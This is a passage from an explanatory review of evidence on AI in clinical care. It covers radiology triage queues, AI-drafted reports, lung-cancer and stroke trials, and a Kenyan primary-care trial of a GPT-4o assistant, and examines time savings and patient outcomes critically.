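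Thompson and colleagues also excluded 5,327 of their original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the recorded finish time of the report was earlier than that of the scan. Staff entered each scan's end time by hand, while the computer logged the report time automatically. A late entry produces this impossible order only if the radiologist reported the scan quickly, so the researchers probably lost many of their fastest reports. Late entries among the remaining scans would make turnaround look shorter than it was.

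The researchers argue that this hardly affects the difference between the two periods, because they treated both the same way. That is reasonable if staff made the same mistakes equally often in both. But if the AI did speed up reporting, more of the later reports would have had impossible times, and the analysis would have lost some of the software's best results. The errors could therefore have made the time saved look larger or smaller than it was.

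### Who waits longer

*The M/G/1 priority system* includes a proof that reordering a queue can shorten one group's wait only by lengthening another's. In the busy clinic above, each flagged scan waits 41 minutes less and each unflagged scan waits 4.5 minutes more. There are nine unflagged scans for every flagged one, so the gains and losses cancel out.

Moving a flagged scan up the queue increases the total wait if it takes longer to read than the scans it passes. In Chicago, trainee radiologists spent about 12 minutes on a scan that showed a clot and about six on one that wasn't a chest CT. When a 12-minute scan moves ahead of a six-minute one, it is read six minutes sooner and the other is read 12 minutes later. The swap can still be worthwhile, since a short delay rarely matters for a routine knee X-ray and may matter a great deal for a large clot.

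One tool for a rare condition delays other patients' scans very little. Clot scans were only 0.3% of what the Chicago radiologists read, and a rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that the other scans each waited well under a minute longer. The delay grows as hospitals add more tools, and it matters most to patients with an urgent condition that none of the tools is designed to detect.

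*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA model to several tools and several diseases. By then the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage tools, most of which look for a single condition. In one simulation, a radiologist reads brain scans from patients who may have one of three emergencies: a blocked large artery (which causes a stroke), a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and the skull), or a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain). One AI looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhages, but none looks for subarachnoid haemorrhages.

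Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhages waited considerably longer once the two tools were in use. The paper presents most of these results as graphs, but the formulas for a radiologist who finishes each scan before starting another show roughly how large the effect is. Each reading takes 30 minutes on average, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, and the two tools together flag about 23% of scans.

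| Condition | Does an AI look for it? | Average wait without AI | Average wait with both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked large artery | Yes | 120 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subdural haemorrhage | Yes | 120 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | No | 120 minutes | 140 minutes |

The two-hour waits, which result from assuming a single radiologist and half-hour readings, are longer than an emergency department would normally accept. A doctor who suspected a subarachnoid haemorrhage would probably also phone the radiologist. The example is also artificial because the accuracy figures for the subdural tool come from products that detect brain bleeds in general, which would presumably flag many subarachnoid haemorrhages too. But the same delay would affect any urgent condition without its own tool, and any patient whose disease the AI missed.

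Mastrianni and colleagues also tried the artery tool alone. At the threshold that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with subdural haemorrhages waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the threshold was so low that the tool flagged nearly everything, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. Adding the subdural tool turned this delay into a time saving and barely affected the patients with blocked arteries. But each new tool brings its own false alarms, which slow down patients whom the other tools have correctly flagged, so this result doesn't mean a hospital should buy a tool for every emergency.

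A hospital using several tools also has to decide whether to put all flagged scans in one queue or prioritize some conditions. Prioritizing saves more time for the top condition but makes the others wait slightly longer. These results are simulated, and nobody has yet tested the simulation of several tools against hospital records.

### Shortening each reading

The best evidence that AI can shorten the work on each scan comes from Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals around Chicago. Its engineers built a model that drafts a complete report for any X-ray within seconds, and radiologists edit the draft much as they would edit a trainee's. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from a draft with 11,980 earlier ones that the same radiologists reported without one.

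Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds (15.5%). The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists in the same departments who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the saving.

Quality seems to have held up. Other radiologists graded 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with AI and 16 of those written without it. But corrections include only mistakes that somebody noticed, and 800 reports are too few to reliably detect a small rise in serious errors.

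The study was not randomised, and radiologists had to select the AI draft in their reporting software. If they tended to select it for simpler X-rays, the measured time saving would be too large. The total saving is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues put it at over 63 hours, but saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 X-rays would come to about 98 hours.

Triage software can also shorten readings slightly, since the radiologist opens the scan knowing what the AI found. Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues at Emory University timed radiologists from opening a report to signing it, in the year before and the year after a triage tool for brain bleeds and lung clots was introduced (*Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings Before and After Deployment*). Senior radiologists' median time fell from 194 seconds to 183 on head scans and from 352 to 342 on lung scans. Trainees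 saved 11 seconds on head scans and 16 on lung scans. All four differences were statistically significant, but with this many scans even a trivial change would be. A year's extra experience or a new report template could also explain a difference of about ten seconds.

The time saved also depends on the radiologist. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists each reported 50 stored chest X-rays with and without software that suggested text as they wrote. Writing time fell by 7.8% overall, which could be due to chance, and by 18% for complex reports. It fell by as much as 27% for radiologists who accepted most of the suggestions. Accepting more text without changes is bound to be quicker, so a hospital that measures only time could reward the radiologists who check least.

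Saving a few seconds per scan can shorten waits by minutes when scans are queuing. If the radiologist in the busy clinic above read every scan 15.5% faster, the average wait would fall from 50 minutes to 20 for everyone, without any triage software. Saving even ten seconds on each ten-minute reading would cut the wait to about 45 minutes. In the quiet clinic, reading 15.5% faster would shorten the average wait by less than two minutes.

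These figures hold only if the AI speeds up every scan in the queue and the department's staff and workload stay the same. But most tools handle only one kind of scan, and a manager may respond to faster readings by giving radiologists more work. Northwestern measured the time spent on each X-ray but did not test whether reports reached doctors sooner.

### Why some studies find much larger savings

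The time saved by triage for lung clots varies widely across studies. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a significant saving of 12 minutes and two that found nonsignificant savings of seven or eight minutes. In another study, which looked for clots on scans done for other reasons, the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 (about two and a half hours). For brain bleeds, the Alabama hospital saved no time, but *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a deployment where the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

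These results can all be correct. Doctors who suspect a lung clot or a brain bleed already ask for a quick answer, so triage software can take only minutes off the wait. A scan done for another reason may sit in a routine queue for hours or days, and if it shows a clot, moving it to the front saves nearly all of that time. The five-day saving a vendor advertises can therefore be accurate without applying to a hospital's emergency patients.

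Teleradiology services, where radiologists read scans from many hospitals remotely, have also reported large time savings. *Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) compared 283 emergency head scans from June 2020, before a network began using AI, with 289 from June 2021. Average report turnaround fell by 26.6 minutes. Three of its authors work for Avicenna.AI, the vendor.

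Reordering the scans can't explain most of the 26.6-minute fall in the average. Only 12% of the patients had a bleed, and the AI flagged just 4% of the other scans, so it moved only about 15% of all scans forward. Each flagged scan would have had to save nearly three hours to lower the average for all patients by that much, and more if the other scans waited longer.

The study's other measure, the time from a scan's arrival to the radiologist's assessment, is more informative. It fell by 31.4 minutes for patients with a bleed and by 13.7 minutes for all patients, which implies a fall of about 11 minutes for patients without one. The flags can't have caused that 11-minute fall. The network may have had more staff or fewer scans in the second year, or radiologists may have dealt with scans more quickly when the AI result was negative. The 20-minute difference between patients with and without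 a bleed is a better estimate of the flags' effect, but with only about 35 bleeds in each year, it could easily be due to chance.

How radiologists receive the alert probably matters as well, since a busy radiologist could easily miss the separate window that Alabama's tool used.

### A checklist for time-saving claims

Anyone reading a claim that AI saves time in radiology can ask four questions.

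1. When does the clock start and stop, and does that include the wait in the queue? It also helps to know whether a person or a computer recorded the times, and whether the same system recorded them before and after.
2. How busy were the radiologists? The study should give the number of scans per hour and the number of radiologists on duty, in both periods.
3. At what time of day did the saving occur? Chicago saved time only in working hours, while the teleradiology network saved 26 minutes overnight. The hour itself matters less than the length of the queue at that hour.
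4. Who waited longer? The study should report waits for unflagged scans, for patients whose disease the AI missed, and for patients with other urgent conditions.

In the Singapore study of chest X-rays, which reported a 90.6% reduction in turnaround, Sridharan and colleagues started the clock at the beginning of a reading session and took the times with and without AI from different systems. The times without AI came from the hospital's image archive, apparently in whole minutes, while those with AI came from the AI platform, to the second. The median time per report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, so rounding could account for a noticeable part of the difference.

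The two sessions also differed in workload, and the published times aren't broken down by hour. Even the normal X-rays were reported sooner, so nobody waited longer, but that was because the whole session was much shorter.

With AI, the radiologists finished a normal X-ray in a median of 12 seconds. That may be long enough for an experienced radiologist who agrees with the software, but the study didn't check whether the reports were right. The radiologists were paying some attention, since they removed at least one AI finding from 47% of the X-rays.

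The best evidence that the triage worked comes from within the AI session, where every X-ray was timed the same way and read under the same workload. Radiologists finished the X-rays that the software rated critical a median of 19 minutes after starting, compared with 64 minutes for the normal ones. Without AI, the two groups had not differed significantly. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the 45-minute gap is rough, but it is much more believable than a saving of 13 hours.

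## Following the saved time through to diagnosis and treatment

A faster report helps a patient only if something later in their care also happens sooner. The queueing model of the reading room covers only the time until the radiologist opens the scan. A patient with a suspicious chest X-ray still needs a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists to agree on treatment, and each has its own queue.

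Suppose a CT scanner has a two-week waiting list and no empty slots, and patients are scanned in the order they join the list. If every X-ray is reported half a day sooner, everyone joins the list half a day earlier, waits on it half a day longer, and is scanned at the same time as before. If software speeds up only the flagged reports, those patients are scanned at most half a day sooner, and the patients they overtake are scanned later.

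When the next step is a weekly meeting, a report that arrives 13 hours earlier gets about one patient in 13 into an earlier meeting. That patient waits a week less and the other 12 wait just as long, so the median wait stays the same.

To find the step that limits a pathway, a hospital can record when each event happened for a group of patients with the same suspected disease: the scan, the report, the referral, the next scan, the diagnosis and the first treatment. For each gap, it should ask what the patient was waiting for. Triage software can help if the patient was waiting for someone to read a scan, but not if they were waiting for a slot or a meeting. The hospital should also ask how much earlier treatment would start if the gap disappeared, because no tool for that step can save more time than that.

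### Chest X-rays in five NHS trusts

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether time saved by AI prioritisation led to earlier treatment. Their randomised trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs requested between July 2023 and December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. The software was qXR, made by Qure.ai, which also makes the head-scan tool in the AI-REACT study.

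The software analysed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. LungIMPACT randomised, by day at each site, whether the software also alerted the reporting team to abnormal X-rays so that they could read those first. The trial therefore compared AI with and without prioritisation, not AI with no AI.

| Median time from the X-ray | Without AI priority | With AI priority |
|---|---|---|
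| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan that the report asked for | 7 days | 6 days |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either. The time to a CT scan, 53 days, is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many later scans for unrelated reasons. Among scans within 14 days of the X-ray, the median time was eight days in both groups.

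Thirteen hours is about 1% of a 46-day wait. Patients with cancer may have gained more, because the 13 hours is the change for all X-rays, including normal ones that the software didn't move forward. But even an instant report would have saved a typical patient only about two days, or 4%.

The trial had enough patients to detect a ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis, but not a 13-hour one, even if every patient had gained the full 13 hours. Its result is compatible with anything from a 17% shorter wait to a 16% longer one, or roughly eight days shorter to seven days longer. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect conclusive, which is a little too strong for time to diagnosis but reasonable for time to CT, where the range is only 7% shorter to 2% longer.

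In the same data, patients with cancer whose X-ray both the AI and the reader called abnormal had a median time of eight days to the CT scan and 38 days to diagnosis. Treatment started about a month after that. The X-ray report accounts for about two days of this roughly ten-week pathway, and most of the waiting comes after the CT scan. The gaps between steps are approximate because the medians come from slightly different groups of patients.

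Most CT scans were late too. England's lung cancer guidelines call for one within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Of the 2,766 CT scans within 14 days, 477 met the 72-hour limit and 172 took place on the same day, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* quotes Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, as saying that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next".

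### An earlier trial with same-day CT

An earlier trial led by Woznitza, radioX, used no AI, but faster reporting seemed to make lung cancer diagnosis much quicker. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which covered 8,682 GP-requested X-rays at one London hospital in 2017 and 2018. In randomly chosen half-day sessions, a radiographer trained to write reports read the X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the other sessions, a radiographer reported within 24 hours as usual. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it.

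Report speed can't explain that difference, because the median report took less than an hour in the immediate sessions and one hour in the others. Patients in the comparison group got their reports far sooner than LungIMPACT's patients with AI priority (one hour against 34), yet waited longer for a diagnosis (63 days against 44). The hospitals and years were different, but the comparison suggests that the important factor in radioX was having the CT scan before going home. Fifteen of the patients with cancer had one on the same day.

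The halved wait is probably an overestimate. Only 49 patients had lung cancer, and although the median waits differed by 31 days, the gaps were much smaller among the fastest and slowest patients. The fastest quarter had a diagnosis within 19 days with immediate reporting and within 29 days without it. The slowest quarter waited more than 70 days with it and more than 78 days without it. A gain of about ten days would still be far more than AI priority achieved.

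Woznitza and colleagues think LungIMPACT did not repeat this result because AI priority didn't shorten reporting enough, probably because the trusts had too little capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. The lack of capacity seems more important, since the radioX comparison group had very quick reports and still waited 63 days.

### Testing the AI without changing the pathway

In *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, Patient Safety Learning objects that LungIMPACT left the care pathway unchanged. In its view, the trial showed that hospitals should redesign their pathways but provided little evidence about AI.

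Woznitza and colleagues answer that requiring immediate review on the priority days would have changed the pathway, which would have had its own effect. They also point out that radioX had found a large effect in a similarly stretched service, so the result couldn't have been assumed in advance. Sites could review X-rays immediately in both groups if they normally did so.

Their answer is convincing for a hospital that plans to install the software and change nothing else. Such a hospital should expect LungIMPACT's result. The trial can't show what AI priority would add at a hospital that also offers same-day CT. Testing that would take a comparison group with same-day CT and no AI, because otherwise the software would get credit for a gain that radioX achieved without it.

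Most of the encouraging results are hard to attribute to AI alone. In a 12-month evaluation in NHS Grampian, Scotland, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the health board introduced AI for chest X-rays, according to the LungIMPACT paper. But the board had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a "pathway navigator", and the evaluation included only 68 lung cancers. The cost rose by £3.59 per X-ray. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025), an assessment for the Scottish health service, found little or no published evidence that such tools are clinically effective.

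Breast clinics have reported a much larger gain. ICT&health's *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* describes a programme in which Mirai, a model that estimates breast cancer risk, picked out 525 women, about one in eight of those screened. The clinic read their mammograms immediately and offered further imaging and sometimes a biopsy on the same day. For women who turned out to have cancer, the average wait for a biopsy fell from more than two months to less than ten days. The same-day service shortened the wait, and the AI probably made that service practical by limiting it to one woman in eight.

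Another randomised study of qXR, RADICAL, may help settle the question. It introduced the software in stages at nine Glasgow hospitals, along with a quicker route to CT for flagged patients. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports a total of 87,000 X-rays and lists four papers as still being written. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews for the study, found that staff believed flagged patients were now getting a CT scan within days. That is an impression from 14 people, and the study will need the recorded times to confirm it.

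### Where the AI and the reader disagreed

LungIMPACT also produced one of the largest sets of reviewed disagreements between an AI and its users. The software's findings differed from the written report on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511 (81%).

According to the paper's abstract, the other 6,750 had findings that needed action, but that number appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The paper's breakdown adds up to 4,994, and more than half of those were incidental findings for the patient's GP. A disagreement also doesn't mean the reader missed something important, since the reader might have reported a suspected cancer and differed from the AI only about the size of the heart.

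The 558 patients with lung cancer give a clearer view of what each side missed.

| Reader's report | AI's result | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

In 53 patients, nearly one in ten, the AI called the X-ray abnormal and the reader called it normal. The readers could see the AI's marks, so this may be another case of clinicians dismissing correct advice. These patients waited almost three times as long for a diagnosis as those whose X-rays the AI and the reader both called abnormal, and an earlier CT scan might have found some of the cancers at an earlier stage.

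The AI did not necessarily find 53 cancers that readers missed. "Abnormal" covers any of 29 features, so the software may have marked something other than the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reader definitely made an error, and they plan to study the whole group.

Acting on every mark would also require many CT scans. On 5,783 X-rays, the AI marked a nodule that the reviewers rejected, and 150 of those patients had lung cancer. That is 2.6%, about four times the rate among all the X-rays, so a second look may well be justified. But following up each one with CT would take about 39 scans per cancer, and the reader had probably already suspected some of those cancers for another reason.

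The paper's table of sensitivity and specificity is easy to misread because it covers only the X-rays on which the AI and the reader disagreed about something. It gives a specificity of 40% for opacities (hazy or white areas in the lung), which would be terrible if it applied to all the X-rays. Including the other 65,065 would raise the specificity to about 87% if none of them showed an opacity. Some did, so the real figure is somewhere between 40% and 87%. The table's sensitivities are also unreliable, because it leaves out many X-rays on which the AI and the reader correctly saw the same problem.

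### Stroke alerts that go to the whole team

Stroke care has a much shorter pathway. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it by passing a device up through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works less well the longer it is delayed. The patient is already in hospital and the team can start as soon as it knows about the clot, so the main delays are in spotting the blockage and assembling the team.

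*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested an alert from the company Viz.ai at four Houston-area hospitals. The software looked for a blocked artery on each CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels, and returned a result in under five minutes on average. It then alerted the whole stroke team on their phones, where they could view the images and message each other in the same app. LungIMPACT's alert, by contrast, went only to the people who report X-rays.

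The four hospitals switched on the alerts at six-week intervals in a mostly random order, a stepped-wedge design like that of the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of about 100 minutes. That is about 11% of the total wait, compared with 1% in LungIMPACT. Nearly all of the saving, 9.8 minutes, came after the CT scan began.

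The trial can't show how much of this came from the AI. The messaging let the anaesthetists, nurses and surgeons prepare at the same time instead of one after another. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that staff may also have worked faster because others could see how long they were taking.

Three later studies were not randomised. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 hospitals that introduced Brainomix software with the rest of the country. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) studied patients whom two Catalan hospitals transferred to a specialist centre, before and after the hospitals began using Methinks software. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) compared the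 year before western Sweden introduced Brainomix with the two years after.

| Study | Patients timed | Time saved | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 243 | 11 minutes from arrival to thrombectomy | No significant difference in independence at 90 days |
| England | 747 | 64 minutes from arrival at the first hospital to leaving it | Slightly better at discharge, with too little later data |
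| Catalonia | 111 | 31 minutes from arrival at the first hospital to thrombectomy | No difference in disability at 90 days among all 265 transferred patients |
| Western Sweden | 921 | 12 minutes from CT scan to thrombectomy | No significant difference at 24 hours or 90 days |

The Catalan saving probably didn't come from the AI's predictions. The researchers had hoped the software would spot a blocked artery on a plain CT scan, so doctors could request an ambulance without waiting for an angiogram. The time from arrival to that request hardly changed. But the first hospitals did angiograms on 81% of patients instead of 28%, probably because the scans had become more widely available. The specialist centre therefore had to repeat fewer of them. The doctors there already had a system for sharing images and a stroke specialist on call, so the software had less to improve.

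In Sweden, the time saved came mostly from the smaller hospitals that transfer patients, where the median time from CT scan to thrombectomy fell from 120 minutes to 99. The specialist centre already took about 36 minutes and did not improve significantly overall. Karlsson and colleagues contrast this with an American centre that reported saving 86 minutes, but that centre had started at 207. A hospital that reads about a large saving should therefore compare its own starting time with the study's.

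### More thrombectomies in England

An alert can also help by finding patients who would otherwise not have had a thrombectomy. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that the thrombectomy rate doubled at the 26 evaluation hospitals, from 2.3% of stroke patients to 4.6%. The rate also rose at the other hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the rate at the evaluation hospitals had grown by the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.8%. The remaining increase of about 0.8 percentage points could be due to the AI or to anything else that set those hospitals apart.

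This could understate the effect of the software, because 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using stroke AI by the end. It could also overstate the effect, because the evaluation hospitals were not chosen at random and may have been more eager to improve. Four of the paper's authors work for Brainomix.

The comparison between patients is weaker. Within the evaluation hospitals, doctors used the AI for only 54% of patients, who tended to have more severe strokes and to have been healthier beforehand, both of which make a thrombectomy more likely. At some hospitals, staff may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and they would probably have done so when they already suspected a blocked artery. After adjusting for stroke severity, earlier disability and other factors, the odds of a thrombectomy were 57% higher with AI. When patients were instead weighted so that the two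 groups matched on such factors, the odds were 29% higher. The 64-minute saving in the table compares the same two groups without adjustment.

The evidence that English patients did better with AI is also weak. Nagaratnam and colleagues report that 47.1% of patients were independent at discharge with AI, compared with 45.6% without it. But the count printed for the group without AI (7,238 of 13,293) is 54.4%, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. Data on disability six months later were available for fewer than a quarter of patients.

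### Whether the minutes improve recovery

*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, a 2026 review, concludes that stroke alerts save time but have not yet been shown to preserve patients' function. The studies were too small to show whether they do. In Houston, 32% of patients were independent at 90 days before the alerts and 42% after, but the adjusted result was compatible with anything from a large harm to a large benefit. Confirming a rise from 32% to 35% would take about 3,900 patients in each group, and the Swedish study, the largest with 90-day results, had those results for only 892 patients in total.

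Mortality in Houston fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant drop. An 11-minute saving is very unlikely to have more than halved mortality. The figures aren't adjusted for differences between the patients, and the later group had fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery, which are linked to a higher risk of death. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the explanation isn't clear.

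Earlier treatment improves recovery from this kind of stroke, so a real saving of 11 minutes probably helps some patients, but it will be hard to measure how many. NHS England says every stroke centre in the country has had AI tools since summer 2024, which leaves no hospitals without the tools for comparison. Switching the alerts on and off by day, as LungIMPACT did, would solve that problem, but the Houston researchers had rejected randomising individual patients because they feared confusion about whether an alert was coming could harm patients.

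## Testing language-model assistants in consultations

A language-model assistant advises a clinician who is also listening, examining and typing, often with about ten minutes per patient. The Boston emergency study didn't test this use, because only graders saw o1's answers. The best evidence comes from two studies of the same assistant at Penda Health, a company with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. In both, clinicians who had the assistant wrote better notes, but neither study showed that patients recovered better.

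### How AI Consult works

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and often has no senior colleague to ask. The officers type their notes into an electronic record. Whenever an officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms, test orders or diagnosis, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the note so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o for checking, along with instructions that include a summary of local treatment guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.

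The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still decides whether to change anything.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

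*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda had to redesign the tool before officers used it much. In the first version, officers had to press a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

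### The 2025 study with OpenAI

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. The study's abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The difference probably comes from two swapped digits, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits with AI and the paper lists 20,589. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

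A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which officers had the tool. The paper gives the relative and absolute reductions in errors, which can be used to calculate the approximate error rates.

| Share of visits with an error in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
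| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, but when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of that group said they weren't feeling better. With AI the figure was 3.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. The reviewers' standard was probably very strict, and most of these errors probably did little harm in the first week.

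The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. When two of them read the same record, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

A more serious worry is that the reviewers could judge only what the officer had written. An officer who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer looks the same on paper as one who never asked. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where better records are hardest to distinguish from better care.

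The gains depended on coaching. In the first month, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers whose software ran silently. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, showed officers how they compared with their colleagues, and coached those who ignored alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower in the following seven weeks.

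Visits also took longer with AI, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Nearly all of the extra time was in visits where the officer's changes triggered many checks, which suggests that officers spent it dealing with the alerts.

### The 2026 trial

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no part in the design or analysis.

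The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after three and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, decided which events counted as treatment failures.

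Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The same physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool didn't save time. It also didn't add the three minutes seen in the first study, perhaps because nobody was coaching officers to resolve every alert.

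### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Patients whose officers had AI did slightly worse in the raw figures (an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08) but better after adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The trial randomised officers across the whole network, without balancing them within each clinic. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

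Suppose that AI prevents a fifth of treatment failures at each of two clinics, but that clinic B has sicker patients and more of the officers with AI. A comparison that ignored the difference between clinics could then reverse the result and show more failures with AI.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 500 (3.0%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |
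| Both clinics | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) |

AI did better at each clinic but worse overall, probably because most of its patients were at the clinic where more patients did badly. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this problem. The trial's results for each clinic are odds ratios rather than failure rates, so this explanation is not proven. A few officers with many patients and unusually high or low failure rates could have had a similar effect.

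The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit. NPR reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but noted that it wasn't statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which could slightly change the result because each group had only about 100 failures.

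Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than 14 independent results would be.

### Why better notes didn't lead to better outcomes

Officers in the trial could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement in diagnoses and plans may have been in the wording of the notes and not in patients' care. Where the trial measured specific decisions instead of overall quality, it found no improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% got the right antibiotic treatment (which could mean no antibiotic) with AI, compared with 46% without it. Officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, start treating it, or spot malnutrition in young children. Some of these comparisons involved only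 a few hundred patients, so they can't rule out a modest gain.

Officers often didn't fully follow the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The physicians thought the officer's response wasn't justified in 716 cases.

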